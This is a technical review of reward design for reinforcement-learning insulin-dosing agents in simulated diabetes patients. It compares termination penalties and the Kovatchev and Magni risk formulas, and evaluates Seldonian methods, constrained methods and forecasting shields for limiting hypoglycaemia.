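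$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k c = \frac{c}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^n\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second equals the amount that a penalty of $c/(1-\gamma)$ for ending the episode at step $n$ would subtract. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 100 to each reward therefore has the same effect as a termination penalty of 10,000 points, a tenth of what Fox and colleagues used at first. Surviving at a risk of 6.5 would be worth 9,350 points, while the one-hour fall to 10 mg/dL would be worth about 385.

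Martin and colleagues found the same effect in their idealised agent. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] made death the best outcome instead of the worst, because the value of death stayed at zero while all the other rewards fell.

Fox and colleagues preferred the constant for adapting agents because returns varied less during training, and they thought agents that were already stable did not need the penalty. Even so, the catastrophic failure rate rose from zero before adaptation to 0.5 per cent after five rounds, then settled at 0.22 per cent. An agent rewarded for keeping a patient alive can still kill the patient by mistake, and Fox and colleagues suggest that these agents may have learned to treat their new patients too aggressively.

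### Paying for each safe step

Viroonluecha and colleagues tested a simple reward with no risk function. The agent earns a point for each safe step and nothing more once the episode ends, so no penalty is needed to discourage it from ending the episode. But the reward is the same at 120 mg/dL as at 340. PPO agents with this reward left their patients above 180 mg/dL for 41 to 58 per cent of the time, and most of their episodes ended because glucose was too high.

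The researchers objected to termination penalties but kept a small one, 100 points, in their final design, which rewards only time between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The penalty matters mainly when glucose is far out of range. A step there earns 0, the same as after the patient's death, so without the penalty an agent with no prospect of bringing glucose back into range would have no incentive to keep the patient alive.

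The simulator in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* combines several of these ideas. It gives up to 0.2 points for each step with glucose in range and no meal, dose or exercise. If the episode ends early, it subtracts 2 points for every step that remained. Without discounting, this penalty has the same effect as adding 2 points for each step survived.

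The 2-point penalty for ending the episode suits the rest of the reward. An agent that does nothing while glucose is high loses 0.005 points per step for each mg/dL above 180. Even at 500 mg/dL, it would lose only 1.6 points per step by waiting, which is less than the penalty.

### How large the penalty has to be

Viroonluecha and colleagues object that a termination penalty is another number to tune, and that the right value depends on the expected episode length. Because the agent should never end the episode, they argue that the penalty should in principle be infinite, or at least large enough to outweigh the patient's expected lifetime.

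With a discount factor below 1, it does not have to be infinite, because the losses from surviving have a finite sum however long the patient lives. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a sufficient size. They treat an unsafe state as one that the agent can never leave and in which it loses $C$ points at every step, which is equivalent to a single penalty of $C/(1-\gamma)$. Let $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest ordinary rewards, and let $H$ be the most steps that can pass between the moment when disaster becomes unavoidable and the disaster itself. An optimal agent always chooses a safe action over an unsafe one if

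$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

The delay matters because the agent discounts a penalty that arrives late. In the study by Fox and colleagues, the best ordinary reward is 0 and the worst is about −360, at a glucose level just above 10 mg/dL. Their penalty of 100,000 is large enough if a patient who can no longer be saved reaches 10 mg/dL within about 100 steps, or a little over eight hours. In the first tests by Viroonluecha and colleagues, the worst ordinary reward is about −46, at 350 mg/dL, and a penalty of 50,000 would be enough if the delay were no more than four hours.

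A designer also doesn't have to set the number by hand. Thomas and colleagues recalculate it during training from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far. In tests on simulated robots, their method had fewer safety violations than several other algorithms and earned competitive rewards.

Their proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result and that a safe way forward exists. Glucose control meets neither condition exactly. Meals and sensor errors are random, and with stopping limits as narrow as 70 and 350 mg/dL, even a good agent might eventually leave the range. If every policy eventually ends the episode, a larger penalty gives the agent more reason to delay the end, but the agent cannot learn to avoid it forever.

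Lowering the discount factor does not avoid the problem either. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that a finite penalty is enough in a similar setting, but that it may have to be extremely large for a short-sighted agent. With five-minute steps and a four-hour delay, the formula from Thomas and colleagues requires a single penalty of about 58,000 points for the Magni reward at a discount factor of 0.99, and about 560,000 at 0.9.

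The objection is stronger without discounting. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a small puzzle in which an agent loses a point per move and the goal is further away than an unsafe state. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is only the usual point, the best policy is to go straight there, but if the penalty is more than 2 points, the best policy is to go to the goal.

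In general, the penalty they derive grows with the longest time an episode can be expected to last, as Viroonluecha and colleagues suspected. It is also larger when the agent has less control over the outcome. Their algorithm estimates this penalty during training from the gap between the best and worst returns the agent expects. They tested it on grid puzzles and simulated robots, not on glucose control.

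Nangue Tasse and colleagues also found that too large a penalty slows learning. In the study by Fox and colleagues, the penalty had a worse effect on one virtual patient, adolescent#002, the one who stays below 1,000 mg/dL for ten days without insulin. An agent could avoid the 100,000-point penalty by never dosing this patient. The ordinary penalties for high glucose were much smaller, totaling only about 17,000 points even for a patient held just below 1,000 mg/dL.

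The agents for this patient quickly learned to give no insulin and stopped exploring other doses, which left glucose high 97 per cent of the time. Starting from an agent already trained on another adolescent, and replacing the penalty with the constant, reduced this to 39 per cent.

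## The case for a better reward function

Many researchers respond to these failures by trying to write a better reward. Doctors know that a reading below 54 mg/dL needs treatment at once and that a reading of 200 rarely does. A designer can build that knowledge into the reward the agent receives after each dose.

Improving the reward function matters because only the reward separates good outcomes from bad ones during training. A cap on the dose prevents very large overdoses, but an agent rewarded for pushing glucose too low can still do so with many small doses under the cap. A better reward removes that incentive. Changing the reward also adds nothing to the pump, which runs only the finished policy. The effect can be large. When Tejedor and Myhre varied only the reward, time below 72 mg/dL ranged from zero to 6.68 per cent.

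The difficulty is turning medical knowledge into numbers. Two commonly used glycaemic risk functions differ in how severely they score low blood glucose.

### Two risk formulas

For a glucose reading of $b$ mg/dL, the formulas are

$$\text{Kovatchev: } 10\left[1.509\left((\ln b)^{1.084}-5.381\right)\right]^2$$

$$\text{Magni: } 10\left[3.35506\left((\ln b)^{0.8353}-3.7932\right)\right]^2$$

Both formulas start with the logarithm of glucose, which stretches the low end of the scale and compresses the high end. They raise it to a power and subtract a constant, so the result is zero at one ideal glucose value, negative below it and positive above it. Squaring makes the risk positive on both sides. The ideal value is about 112 mg/dL in Kovatchev's formula and about 139 mg/dL in Magni's.

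| Glucose (mg/dL) | Kovatchev risk | Magni risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36.4 | 75.3 |
| 54 | 18.5 | 42.9 |
| 70 | 7.8 | 22.3 |
| 180 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 250 | 22.4 | 15.7 |
| 400 | 57.0 | 50.3 |

Kovatchev's formula gives almost the same risk at the two edges of the target range, 70 and 180 mg/dL, but the risk climbs faster on the low side. A fall of 16 mg/dL from 70 more than doubles it, while a rise of 16 from 180 increases it by only about 40 per cent. This may be why researchers often describe the formula as harsher on lows. But glucose can rise much further above the target range than it can fall below it. A reading of 54, the threshold for level 2 hypoglycaemia, has the same Kovatchev risk as a reading of 232 and a lower risk than a reading of 250. Under Magni's formula, glucose would have to reach about 368 to match the risk at 54.

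The difference is large enough to change what an agent learns. In the earlier worked example, an agent that minimises the average Kovatchev risk would choose a mean glucose of about 126 mg/dL, the same as an agent rewarded for time in range, and 3.6 per cent of readings would be below 72. An agent that minimises the average Magni risk would choose a mean of about 150, with only 0.5 per cent of readings below 72 but 16 per cent above 180.

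This is a likely reason why "risk-based" rewards have produced such different results. The Tromsø agent that used Kovatchev's formula led to more hypoglycaemia than standard treatment, while Fox and colleagues used Magni's and found that it led to less hypoglycaemia than the other rewards they tried. The two studies also used different simulators and learning algorithms, so the formula may not fully explain the difference.

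*Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared the two formulas with a zone reward, which targets a range of glucose values instead of a single value. In three simulated scenarios, the zone reward did better than both on several measures, including the share of results in the best zone of a standard grid for glucose control (22.2 per cent). A designer who has decided how heavily to penalize low glucose therefore still has to decide how the reward should behave near the target.

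### What Magni's formula achieved

The best-known result for a risk-based reward comes from Fox and colleagues (2020), who trained agents for 30 virtual patients and tested them on 100 ten-day runs for each of three training attempts. They compared the agents with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, and also tested versions of both that received a calculated dose of insulin at each announced meal. The table gives medians.

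| Controller | Magni risk | In range (%) | Below 70 mg/dL (%) | Above 180 mg/dL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 8.86 | 71.68 | 1.98 | 24.71 |
| Agent | 6.50 | 72.68 | 0.73 | 26.17 |
| PID, meals announced | 8.31 | 76.54 | 3.23 | 18.74 |
| Agent, meals announced | 4.24 | 77.12 | 0.00 | 22.36 |

Without meal announcements, the agent's median time in hypoglycaemia was about 18 minutes a day lower than the PID controller's, and its median time in hyperglycaemia was about 21 minutes a day higher. Magni's formula favours this kind of trade-off. Time in range barely differed, so a comparison on that measure alone would have missed most of the benefit.

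But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Fox and colleagues tuned the PID controllers for each patient to minimise the same Magni risk, and those controllers still caused more lows. Part of the agent's advantage came from giving most of its insulin for a meal within an hour. The PID controllers took more than 90 minutes, and late insulin is more likely to cause a low after the meal. The results show that a capable agent can do well with Magni's formula as its reward, but not how much worse the same agent would have done with Kovatchev's.

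The field has not settled on Magni's formula since then. Two of the 2026 papers below start from Kovatchev's, and others use hand-written scores.

### How published rewards trade lows for highs

Readers can work out how a published reward weighs low glucose against high glucose by comparing its scores for a reading of each. The raw scores can mislead, because some rewards add points for good glucose and others only subtract points for bad glucose. A fairer measure is the penalty for a reading, which is the best available score minus the score for that reading. If the penalty at 54 mg/dL is three times the penalty at 250 mg/dL, the agent should accept up to three extra minutes at 250 to avoid one minute at 54.

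Four of the rewards in the table come from papers already described. The other three are:

- Ahmad, Beneyto and colleagues (2024), in *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems*, trained agents to choose insulin doses for meals in simulated adults. The agent gets one score per meal, based on the highest and lowest glucose in the next four hours.
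- Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, trained a model on hospital records to recommend hourly insulin doses on the first day after an operation.
- Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, published a dataset of more than 375,000 insulin decisions in intensive care, with a reward for training the first models on it.

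| Reward | Score at 54 mg/dL | Score at 250 mg/dL | Cost of 54 as a multiple of the cost of 250 | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tromsø asymmetric reward | −100 | 0 | 101 | Agent controls only background insulin |
| Fox and colleagues | −42.9 | −15.7 | 2.7 | Penalty for ending the episode |
| Ahmad and colleagues | −60 | −15 | 1.7 | Limits based on insulin still active |
| Desman and colleagues | −1 | −1 | 1.0 | Dose cap, penalty for large doses, cautious learning from records |
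| *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* | −10 | −10 | 1.0 | Dose cap, learning kept close to recorded doses |
| Frost and Harris | −0.13 | −0.17 | 0.9 | Limited dose changes, cautious learning from records |
| *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* | Smoothed between 40 and 70 | Minus the scaled Kovatchev risk | Unclear at 54; at least 15 at 40 or below | Forecasts that screen out risky doses, backup controller |

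The Tromsø asymmetric reward is by far the most cautious. It penalises one step at 54 as much as 101 steps at 250. It also gives the same score at 181 as at 400, so once glucose is high, the agent can only improve its score by bringing glucose back into range. This was enough in the Tromsø simulations, where the agent produced less hyperglycaemia than standard treatment, but an agent might learn to give too little insulin if the effects of its doses were less certain.

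The meal reward of Ahmad and colleagues gives the agent 50 points for a meal with no highs or lows, −60 for a low of 54 mg/dL and −15 for a peak of 250 mg/dL. Compared with a meal with no highs or lows, the low loses the agent 110 points and the peak 65, so the low is less than twice as bad as the peak, although the penalties differ by a factor of four. The reward remains positive for peaks up to 230 mg/dL because the agent doesn't know how much carbohydrate a meal contains and the researchers preferred mild highs to the risk of a low. If a meal leads to both a high peak and a low, only the low counts.

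Their results also show that much depends on things other than the reward. When the simulated patients announced their meals, the median patient spent no time below 70 mg/dL under the trained agents. With the same reward function, the figure was about 0.9 per cent when the system had to detect meals itself, which took 30 to 40 minutes and delayed the insulin.

Desman and colleagues use a reward that encourages caution about hypoglycaemia through its target range. The best score, 0.2, applies from 140 to 180 mg/dL, the range recommended for critically ill patients, so an agent that stays within it has a margin of at least 70 mg/dL above hypoglycaemia. Below 140 the score falls in a straight line, and a reading of 100 gets −0.49, slightly worse than the −0.40 for a reading of 200. Every reading below 70 or from 220 up gets −1, so 30 mg/dL scores the same as 220. This is a weakness because the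 agent has no reason to prefer a mild low to a severe one.

The same reward subtracts 0.001 times the square of the dose to discourage large corrections. At the maximum dose of 10 units an hour, this penalty is 0.1 points, much less than the 1.2 points lost when glucose drops from the target range to a low. The hard cap on the dose probably does more to limit large corrections.

In the patient-specific controller, only the safeguards can provide extra protection against low blood glucose, and the dose cap is loose. The researchers set it at twice the highest insulin rate in the records because most of the patients often had high blood glucose.

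Frost and Harris describe their reward as a transformed version of Magni's risk index and cite a 2007 paper by Magni and colleagues, but the constants are Kovatchev's. The confusion is understandable, since Kovatchev was an author of that paper too. If $f$ is the expression in Kovatchev's square brackets, the reward as printed is

$$\max\left(0.051-0.1f^2,\ 0.51-f^2\right)$$

Between about 77 and 165 mg/dL, the second expression is larger and the reward is positive. Outside that range, the first is larger, so the penalty grows only a tenth as fast as it would under the second. Frost and Harris intended to penalise highs and lows heavily, but taking the larger of the two expressions has the opposite effect. If the second expression applied at every glucose level, a reading of 54 mg/dL would score −1.34 instead of −0.13.

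*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tries to fix a weakness in an earlier reward based on Kovatchev's formula. That reward scaled the risk to scores between −1 and 0 and gave −15 for glucose of 40 mg/dL or less. Scores between 40 and 70 were still relatively high, and the researchers worried that an agent would respond too weakly to mild lows. They replaced the scores in that range with a smooth curve that falls from the ordinary score at 70 to 0 at 40. This makes sense only if ordinary scores are positive, but the formula they started from never gives a positive score, so it is unclear how the new reward weighs a glucose of 54 against high glucose. It clearly penalizes a step at 40 or below at least 15 times as heavily as a step at any high glucose level.

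A reward based on a medical formula is not always cautious. Three of the seven rewards, all from 2025 or 2026, penalise a glucose level of 54 mg/dL no more than one of 250 mg/dL. Their designers also rely on caps and cautious learning methods, so it is hard to tell how much of any safe behaviour is due to the reward.

### Checking a reward before training

A designer can find out that a reward is badly balanced without training an agent. In a 2023 offline study, Beolet and colleagues screened several candidate rewards against records from users of a commercial closed-loop system. They added up the rewards that the recorded glucose values would have earned for each patient on each day. A good reward should be high on days that a doctor would call good, so they checked how closely the daily totals followed clinical measures such as time in range and time below range.

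Magni's formula and a triangular reward had the weakest correlation with time in range and time below range. This result need not conflict with the experience of Fox and colleagues, because the check and the training experiment measure different things. The low correlation also partly reflects differences that a designer might want. The people in the records spent 30.3 per cent of their time above 180 mg/dL and only 1.3 per cent below 70, so highs account for most of the difference between a good day and a bad one. Time in range counts 181 as out of range, while Magni's formula gives it a risk of only about 3. Time below range counts 40 and 69 equally, while Magni's formula gives 40 more than three times the risk of 69.

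The binary reward passes the time-in-range part of the check perfectly because its daily total is time in range, but Beolet and colleagues found in later tests that it gave agents too little information at high glucose. The records also come from a working controller and contain no deliberate overdoses of the kind an agent might discover. Correlating a reward with past days can therefore show that it misjudges ordinary treatment, but can't reveal a flaw that appears only when an agent exploits it.

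A different check comes from research on self-driving cars. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, recommends finding two outcomes that everyone would rank the same way and testing whether the reward agrees. For example, everyone prefers a car that stays parked to one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of nine published driving rewards that he and his colleagues could test, seven gave the crash a higher total, because the points for progress outweighed the penalty for crashing.

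The same test works for glucose. Suppose a patient could spend one hour at 40 mg/dL or several hours at 200. Ignoring discounting, the hour at 40 is equivalent to about three hours at 200 under Kovatchev's formula, about twelve under Magni's, two under the cardiac surgery reward, and one under the patient-specific controller's reward. A doctor who would accept a whole afternoon at 200 to spare a patient an hour at 40 can rule out all of these rewards except Magni's in a few minutes. The test also covers outcomes that are too dangerous to appear in any patient's records.

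Such checks depend on papers printing the reward correctly. Fox and colleagues give Magni's formula with a bracket in the wrong place. As printed, it yields a risk of 553 at 70 mg/dL, although the text gives 25 and the corrected formula gives 22.3. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* has the same kind of error in Kovatchev's formula. As printed, that formula has its lowest risk at about 25 mg/dL, so an agent trained on it would learn to keep a patient's glucose at a level that could kill. The papers' descriptions show that both errors are misprints.

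Missing details are a problem too. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox and his colleagues found that only one of ten driving papers fully described its reward, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step. A reader needs all four to work out what an agent gains from a given outcome.

### Tuning by trial and error

Critics of reward design object that the weights don't really represent medical knowledge. A designer picks weights, trains an agent, dislikes the result and changes the weights. *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* is unusually open about this process. The researchers began with a stepped reward, scaled the scores to between −1 and 1 to make training more stable, added slopes, and then adjusted the slopes. The version that produced the most time in range gives a score of −0.76 at 54 mg/dL and −0.75 at 250 mg/dL.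 The researchers didn't offer a medical reason for treating these two levels as almost equally bad, and it is hard to see one.

Tuning a reward by trial and error is normal practice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reports that all eight teams that described their methods for the paper had worked this way. Knox reports a survey of 24 experienced practitioners in which 92 per cent had done so for their most recent reward. Beolet and colleagues screened their candidates first, but they still went on to compare rewards by training agents on them.

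A reward can become overfitted to one algorithm and one set of conditions. Serena Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an agent has to find both food and water. They ranked many rewards by how well agents trained on them performed, then changed the algorithm or its settings and ranked them again. The two rankings had little or no correlation. When they asked experts to design a reward for the task, 68 per cent chose one that was overfitted in this way. One participant's first reward led to an average score of 138,092 with a particular algorithm, while their final choice scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

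Some of the experts' rewards also described the wrong task. When the researchers moved the food and water further apart, 53 per cent of the rewards no longer made good behaviour optimal, so even an algorithm that optimised them perfectly would not have behaved well. Knox attributes this to a habit of 83 per cent of the experts, who ranked situations from best to worst and gave each a number without working out how the numbers would add up over time.

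A glycaemic risk function can lead to the same mistake. The function gives each glucose value a score that looks sensible on its own, but the agent maximises the sum of these scores, which led to the overdoses that ended episodes early.

These findings are a strong argument against choosing a reward by looking at what the trained agent does, but a weaker one against reward design itself, because a designer can tune the weights without relying on the agent's behavior. Knox suggests starting with the few outcomes that separate success from failure and combining them in a simple formula. Before training the agent, the designer adjusts the weights until the formula ranks possible outcomes the way the people affected would rank them. Knox calls this a sketch and says the field has no established best practices yet.

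Glucose control suits this approach better than driving does. A driving reward may have to balance speed, comfort, traffic rules and collisions, while most of what matters about an insulin policy shows in the glucose readings. In the worked example, the choice depended only on one weight, $w$, for how much worse a low is than a high. A diabetes specialist can give a range for $w$ without knowing reinforcement learning.

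Knox also advises designers to reward outcomes, not the methods expected to produce them. By that standard, the dose penalty in the cardiac surgery reward is questionable, since a large dose is harmful only if it leads to low blood glucose. *GUIDE* departs further from this advice by adding terms for the timing and consistency of a patient's actions, such as how long it has been since the last meal or insulin dose. Each of these terms has an upper and a lower limit, so an agent can't collect unlimited points from one of them while neglecting glucose. The glucose part of the reward adds up scores for the next hour of predicted readings, so the score for a dose includes some of its delayed effect, although insulin can keep lowering glucose for several hours.

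*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) presents a metric for how closely a reward function's ranking of possible outcomes matches a person's ranking. A designer could use it to compare Kovatchev's and Magni's formulas with the judgement of a panel of doctors before training an agent. However, if the doctors' stated preferences don't reflect how harmful they believe low blood glucose is, a badly balanced reward can still get a high score.

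## The case for safety limits outside the reward

A designer who doubts that any reward will penalise hypoglycaemia correctly can set a separate limit on how much of it the agent may cause, and use the reward to describe good glucose control in general. An agent trained on a reward alone will allow more hypoglycaemia whenever it gains enough reward elsewhere, but a separate limit applies however large those gains are.

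*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Philip Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019; not the Thomas cited above for termination penalties) gives two reasons why a larger penalty for lows cannot replace a safety limit outside the reward. First, nobody knows in advance how large the penalty must be to prevent lows without leaving glucose high. Second, learning algorithms work from limited and noisy data, so even with a perfect reward they can return a policy that scores worse on that reward than the one it replaces.

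The earlier worked example illustrates the first reason. A weight of 5.4 on lows kept 1.2 per cent of readings below 72 mg/dL in a patient whose readings had a standard deviation of 30. In a patient with a standard deviation of 40, the same weight would leave 2.4 per cent of readings low. Keeping lows at 1.2 per cent would take a weight of about 12, and a third of readings would then be above 180. The weight has to change between these patients, but a limit of 1.2 per cent can stay the same. For any one patient in this example, though, the right weight leads to the same policy as the limit, so a separate limit is unnecessary if someone knows what the weight should be.

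### The Seldonian method

Thomas and colleagues call their algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. In the version for reinforcement learning, the algorithm starts with records of a patient's days under the current treatment and proceeds as follows:

1. The user states a limit. For diabetes, this is a second reward that penalises only low glucose, and the new policy must not score worse on it than the current one. The user also chooses how often the algorithm may get this wrong.
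2. The algorithm splits the records in two. It uses the first part to pick a candidate policy that should do well on the main reward and is likely to pass the coming test.
3. It tests the candidate on the second part, using a standard statistical tool such as Student's t-test to put a confidence bound on the candidate's low-glucose score.
4. If the bound meets the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the patient keeps the current treatment.

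The split matters because the algorithm chose the candidate for its good score on the first part of the data, so that score is probably too favourable. The algorithm did not use the second part to make its choice.

Formally, let $D$ be the records, $a(D)$ the policy that the algorithm returns, and $r_1$ the low-glucose reward for a day $H$. The algorithm has to satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta, \qquad g(\theta) = E[r_1(H)\mid\theta_0] - E[r_1(H)\mid\theta]$$

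where $\theta_0$ is the current policy and $\theta$ the new one. The function $g$ is positive when the new policy causes more low glucose. If $\delta$ is 0.05, then at most 5 per cent of possible sets of records would lead the algorithm to return a policy that breaks the limit. This is a statement about the algorithm's mistakes, and it does not mean that the patient has a 5 per cent chance of a low.

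*AI Safety*, a UMass Amherst web page about the method, explains that the guarantee stops short of certainty because an algorithm that had to be certain could never change anything. According to the page, "no solution found" can result when the user sets a limit that no policy can meet or asks for high confidence with too little data.

A dose cap is also a limit outside the reward, but setting one requires different knowledge than the Seldonian method does. An earlier version of the paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), points out that a user who restricts an algorithm to safe policies must already know which policies are safe. In the Seldonian method, the user describes the bad outcome, and the algorithm uses the data to determine which policies lead to it.

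### The bolus calculator experiment

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on a bolus calculator, which sets the insulin dose before each meal. The dose is

$$\frac{\text{glucose} - 108}{CF} + \frac{\text{carbohydrate in the meal}}{CR}$$

Here $CR$ is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and $CF$ is how far one unit lowers glucose. Background insulin stayed constant. The researchers used one adult from a licensed version of the UVA/Padova simulator, who ate three randomly sized meals a day at random times.

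The researchers assumed that a doctor had proposed a range of 8.5 to 11 for $CR$ and 10 to 15 for $CF$. Eighty grams of carbohydrate would get 9.4 units of insulin at a $CR$ of 8.5 and 7.3 units at 11. The best $CR$ was about 10, and lower values caused more hypoglycaemia. Each simulated day used a random pair of settings from the doctor's ranges. The algorithm then had to choose among 27 narrower pairs of ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area.

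The algorithm estimated how a narrower range of settings would perform by reweighting the recorded days, a technique called importance sampling. Days with settings inside the narrower range counted four times and the rest not at all, so four months of records contained only about 30 relevant days. Meals also made the days vary widely. The researchers therefore added predictions from a model of a similar patient. These made the estimates more precise, even though the settings that worked best in the model would have caused frequent hypoglycaemia in the target patient.

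The researchers set $\delta$ at 0.05 and ran 200 trials. They also ran a standard algorithm that used the same estimates but returned the range with the highest predicted reward. The standard algorithm often chose settings that increased low glucose, although its reward penalised lows. The Seldonian algorithm did not do so in any trial, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. No failures in 200 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, well below the 5 per cent limit set by $\delta$.

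The standard algorithm's reward, which came from earlier work, may have contributed to its poor results. This reward penalises the squared distance from 108 mg/dL, with twice the weight on the low side. Even so, the penalty for a reading of 54 is only 0.3 times the penalty for a reading of 250. But in many of the bad trials, the new settings also scored worse on the main reward than the old ones. A better-balanced reward might not have prevented those failures, because the algorithm had misjudged the settings from noisy data, which is the kind of error that the safety test addresses directly.

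The guarantee applies to each patient separately, so a good average can't hide a badly affected individual. Thomas and colleagues report that the approach also worked for the simulator's other adults. However, the guarantee covers only the change of treatment. While the algorithm collects data, the patient spends months on randomly varied settings, some of them poor, protected only by the range the doctor chose. The confidence bound is also approximate, because the version the researchers used assumes that averages over a limited number of days follow a known distribution.

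### Constrained reinforcement learning

Most research on safety limits uses a different method, constrained reinforcement learning. The designer writes a cost function $C$ alongside the reward $R$ and sets a budget $d$ for the total cost. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

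where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ the action at step $t$. If the cost were 1 for every step below 70 mg/dL and 0 otherwise, then without discounting $d$ would be the average number of low steps allowed per episode.

A common solution is to subtract the cost, multiplied by a weight, from the reward. During training, the algorithm raises the weight when the average cost is over budget and lowers it when the cost is under budget. In the worked example, the weight would move towards 5.4 for the first patient and 12 for the second without anyone having to guess these values. Other algorithms, such as constrained policy optimisation (CPO), take the budget into account each time they update the policy.

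The constraint in constrained reinforcement learning, like the Seldonian limit, applies to an average, so a policy that causes no lows on most days but occasionally causes a severe one can satisfy either. Constrained reinforcement learning gives less assurance than the Seldonian method because it does not test the finished policy on separate data or put a confidence bound on that average.

### Limits that failed on new patients

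*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether such limits carry over to new patients. The researchers trained eight constrained algorithms for type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with a pump and type 2 without one. They trained each separately for children, adolescents and adults, which made 72 combinations. The agents recommended meals and mealtime insulin, while background insulin stayed fixed.

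The researchers trained each agent for five million steps on a single virtual patient. They then tested it, with no further training, for seven simulated days on each of the nine other patients in the same age group. Their targets were time in range above 80 per cent and an average Kovatchev risk below 5.

On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms met both targets, with 83 to 89 per cent of time in range and a risk between 3.3 and 4.8. On new patients, all seven missed both targets. Time in range fell to between 74 and 78 per cent, and the risk rose to between 5.7 and 6.6. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, never learned to control glucose even in its training patient, and kept it in range only 37 per cent of the time.

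Training on one patient makes this a hard test, and agents trained on many patients might have lost less. The researchers chose it because a real clinic would have little data on any new patient. Their result is a serious problem for training a constrained agent in a simulator and then using it on real patients, because the budget in the formula applies only to the simulated patients.

### Checking each dose with a shield

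The same researchers then added a shield, a program that checks the agent's choices while the agent is in use. Every five minutes, the agent assigns a probability to each possible dose. The shield takes the most probable doses, pairs each with every possible meal size, and forecasts glucose for the next two hours. If a forecast drops below 80 mg/dL or rises too high, the shield makes that choice much less probable. The forecasting model adapts to each patient using recent readings, but the agent itself doesn't change.

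Below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrate regardless of the forecast. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, it does not intervene, because acting on forecasts in that range had led to repeated, unnecessary snacks.

The researchers compared this with a simpler shield that used fixed rules, modelled partly on how commercial pumps suspend insulin. It blocked mealtime insulin when glucose was below 100 and falling, gave carbohydrate when glucose was below 70, and forced a correction dose when glucose was above 250 unless enough insulin was still active. The table gives results for new patients with type 1 diabetes, averaged over the seven algorithms that had trained successfully.

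| Type 1 diabetes, new patients | Time in range (%) | Low-glucose events (%) | High-glucose events (%) | Kovatchev risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.8 | 11.9 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| Fixed rules | 75.7 | 2.7 | 12.0 | 8.3 |
| Forecasting shield | 84.1 | 7.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

The paper doesn't define "event", but the percentages are probably not shares of time, because adding them to the time in range does not give 100%.

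The forecasting shield brought the averages back within both original targets. It reduced lows by more than a third without adding highs, which a better-balanced reward usually cannot do. The fixed rules prevented far more lows but caused many more highs, and the researchers conclude that the rules often made control worse.

That conclusion depends on how much worse a low is than a high. Compared with the fixed rules, the forecasting shield allowed 4.5 percentage points more low-glucose events and 10.1 points fewer high-glucose events. On these figures, the fixed rules are the better choice for someone who considers a low more than about 2.2 times as bad as a high. The forecasting shield scores better on the table's risk index partly because Kovatchev's formula penalises lows fairly lightly.

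The gains from shielding varied with the type of diabetes. The paper's abstract reports that time in range rose by 13 to 14 points for two strong algorithms, PPO-Lag and CPO. Those results are for type 2 diabetes with a pump; in type 1, the same algorithms gained 8.1 and 4.7 points. The average gain in type 1 across all eight algorithms was about 4.5 points according to the paper's table, although its text gives 6.08. PCPO barely improved in type 1, since the shield mainly selects from doses that the agent already tends to choose.

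The shield's safety proof depends on the accuracy of the forecasts. If the model has a given probability of never overestimating glucose by more than 10 mg/dL during the two hours, a dose whose forecast stays at or above 80 mg/dL has at least that probability of keeping real glucose at or above 70. The researchers based the 10-point margin on a typical forecasting error of 4.4 mg/dL. That margin is too small for the errors in a separate test on unseen patients with type 1 diabetes, which averaged about 13 mg/dL for adults, 16 for adolescents and 30 for children.

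The two-hour forecast also ends before a dose stops acting, so a dose can pass the check and still contribute to a low in the third hour, when the shield can only recommend food. The agents and the forecasting model had information about the next scheduled meal, and the researchers warn that an unannounced meal could make the forecasts wrong.

### A controller with a dose limiter

*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* combines a forecast with a rule for adjusting the dose. At each step, the system simulates 30 possible sequences of doses over the next 30 minutes and discards those that lead to unsafe glucose. The paper gives the lower threshold as 54 mg/dL in one place and 70 in another, where it also adds an upper threshold of 250. The system uses the first dose of the best remaining sequence. If none remains, the limiter multiplies the agent's dose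 by

$$c \times \frac{g_t}{112.5} \times \left(\frac{g_t}{g_{t-1}}\right)^2$$

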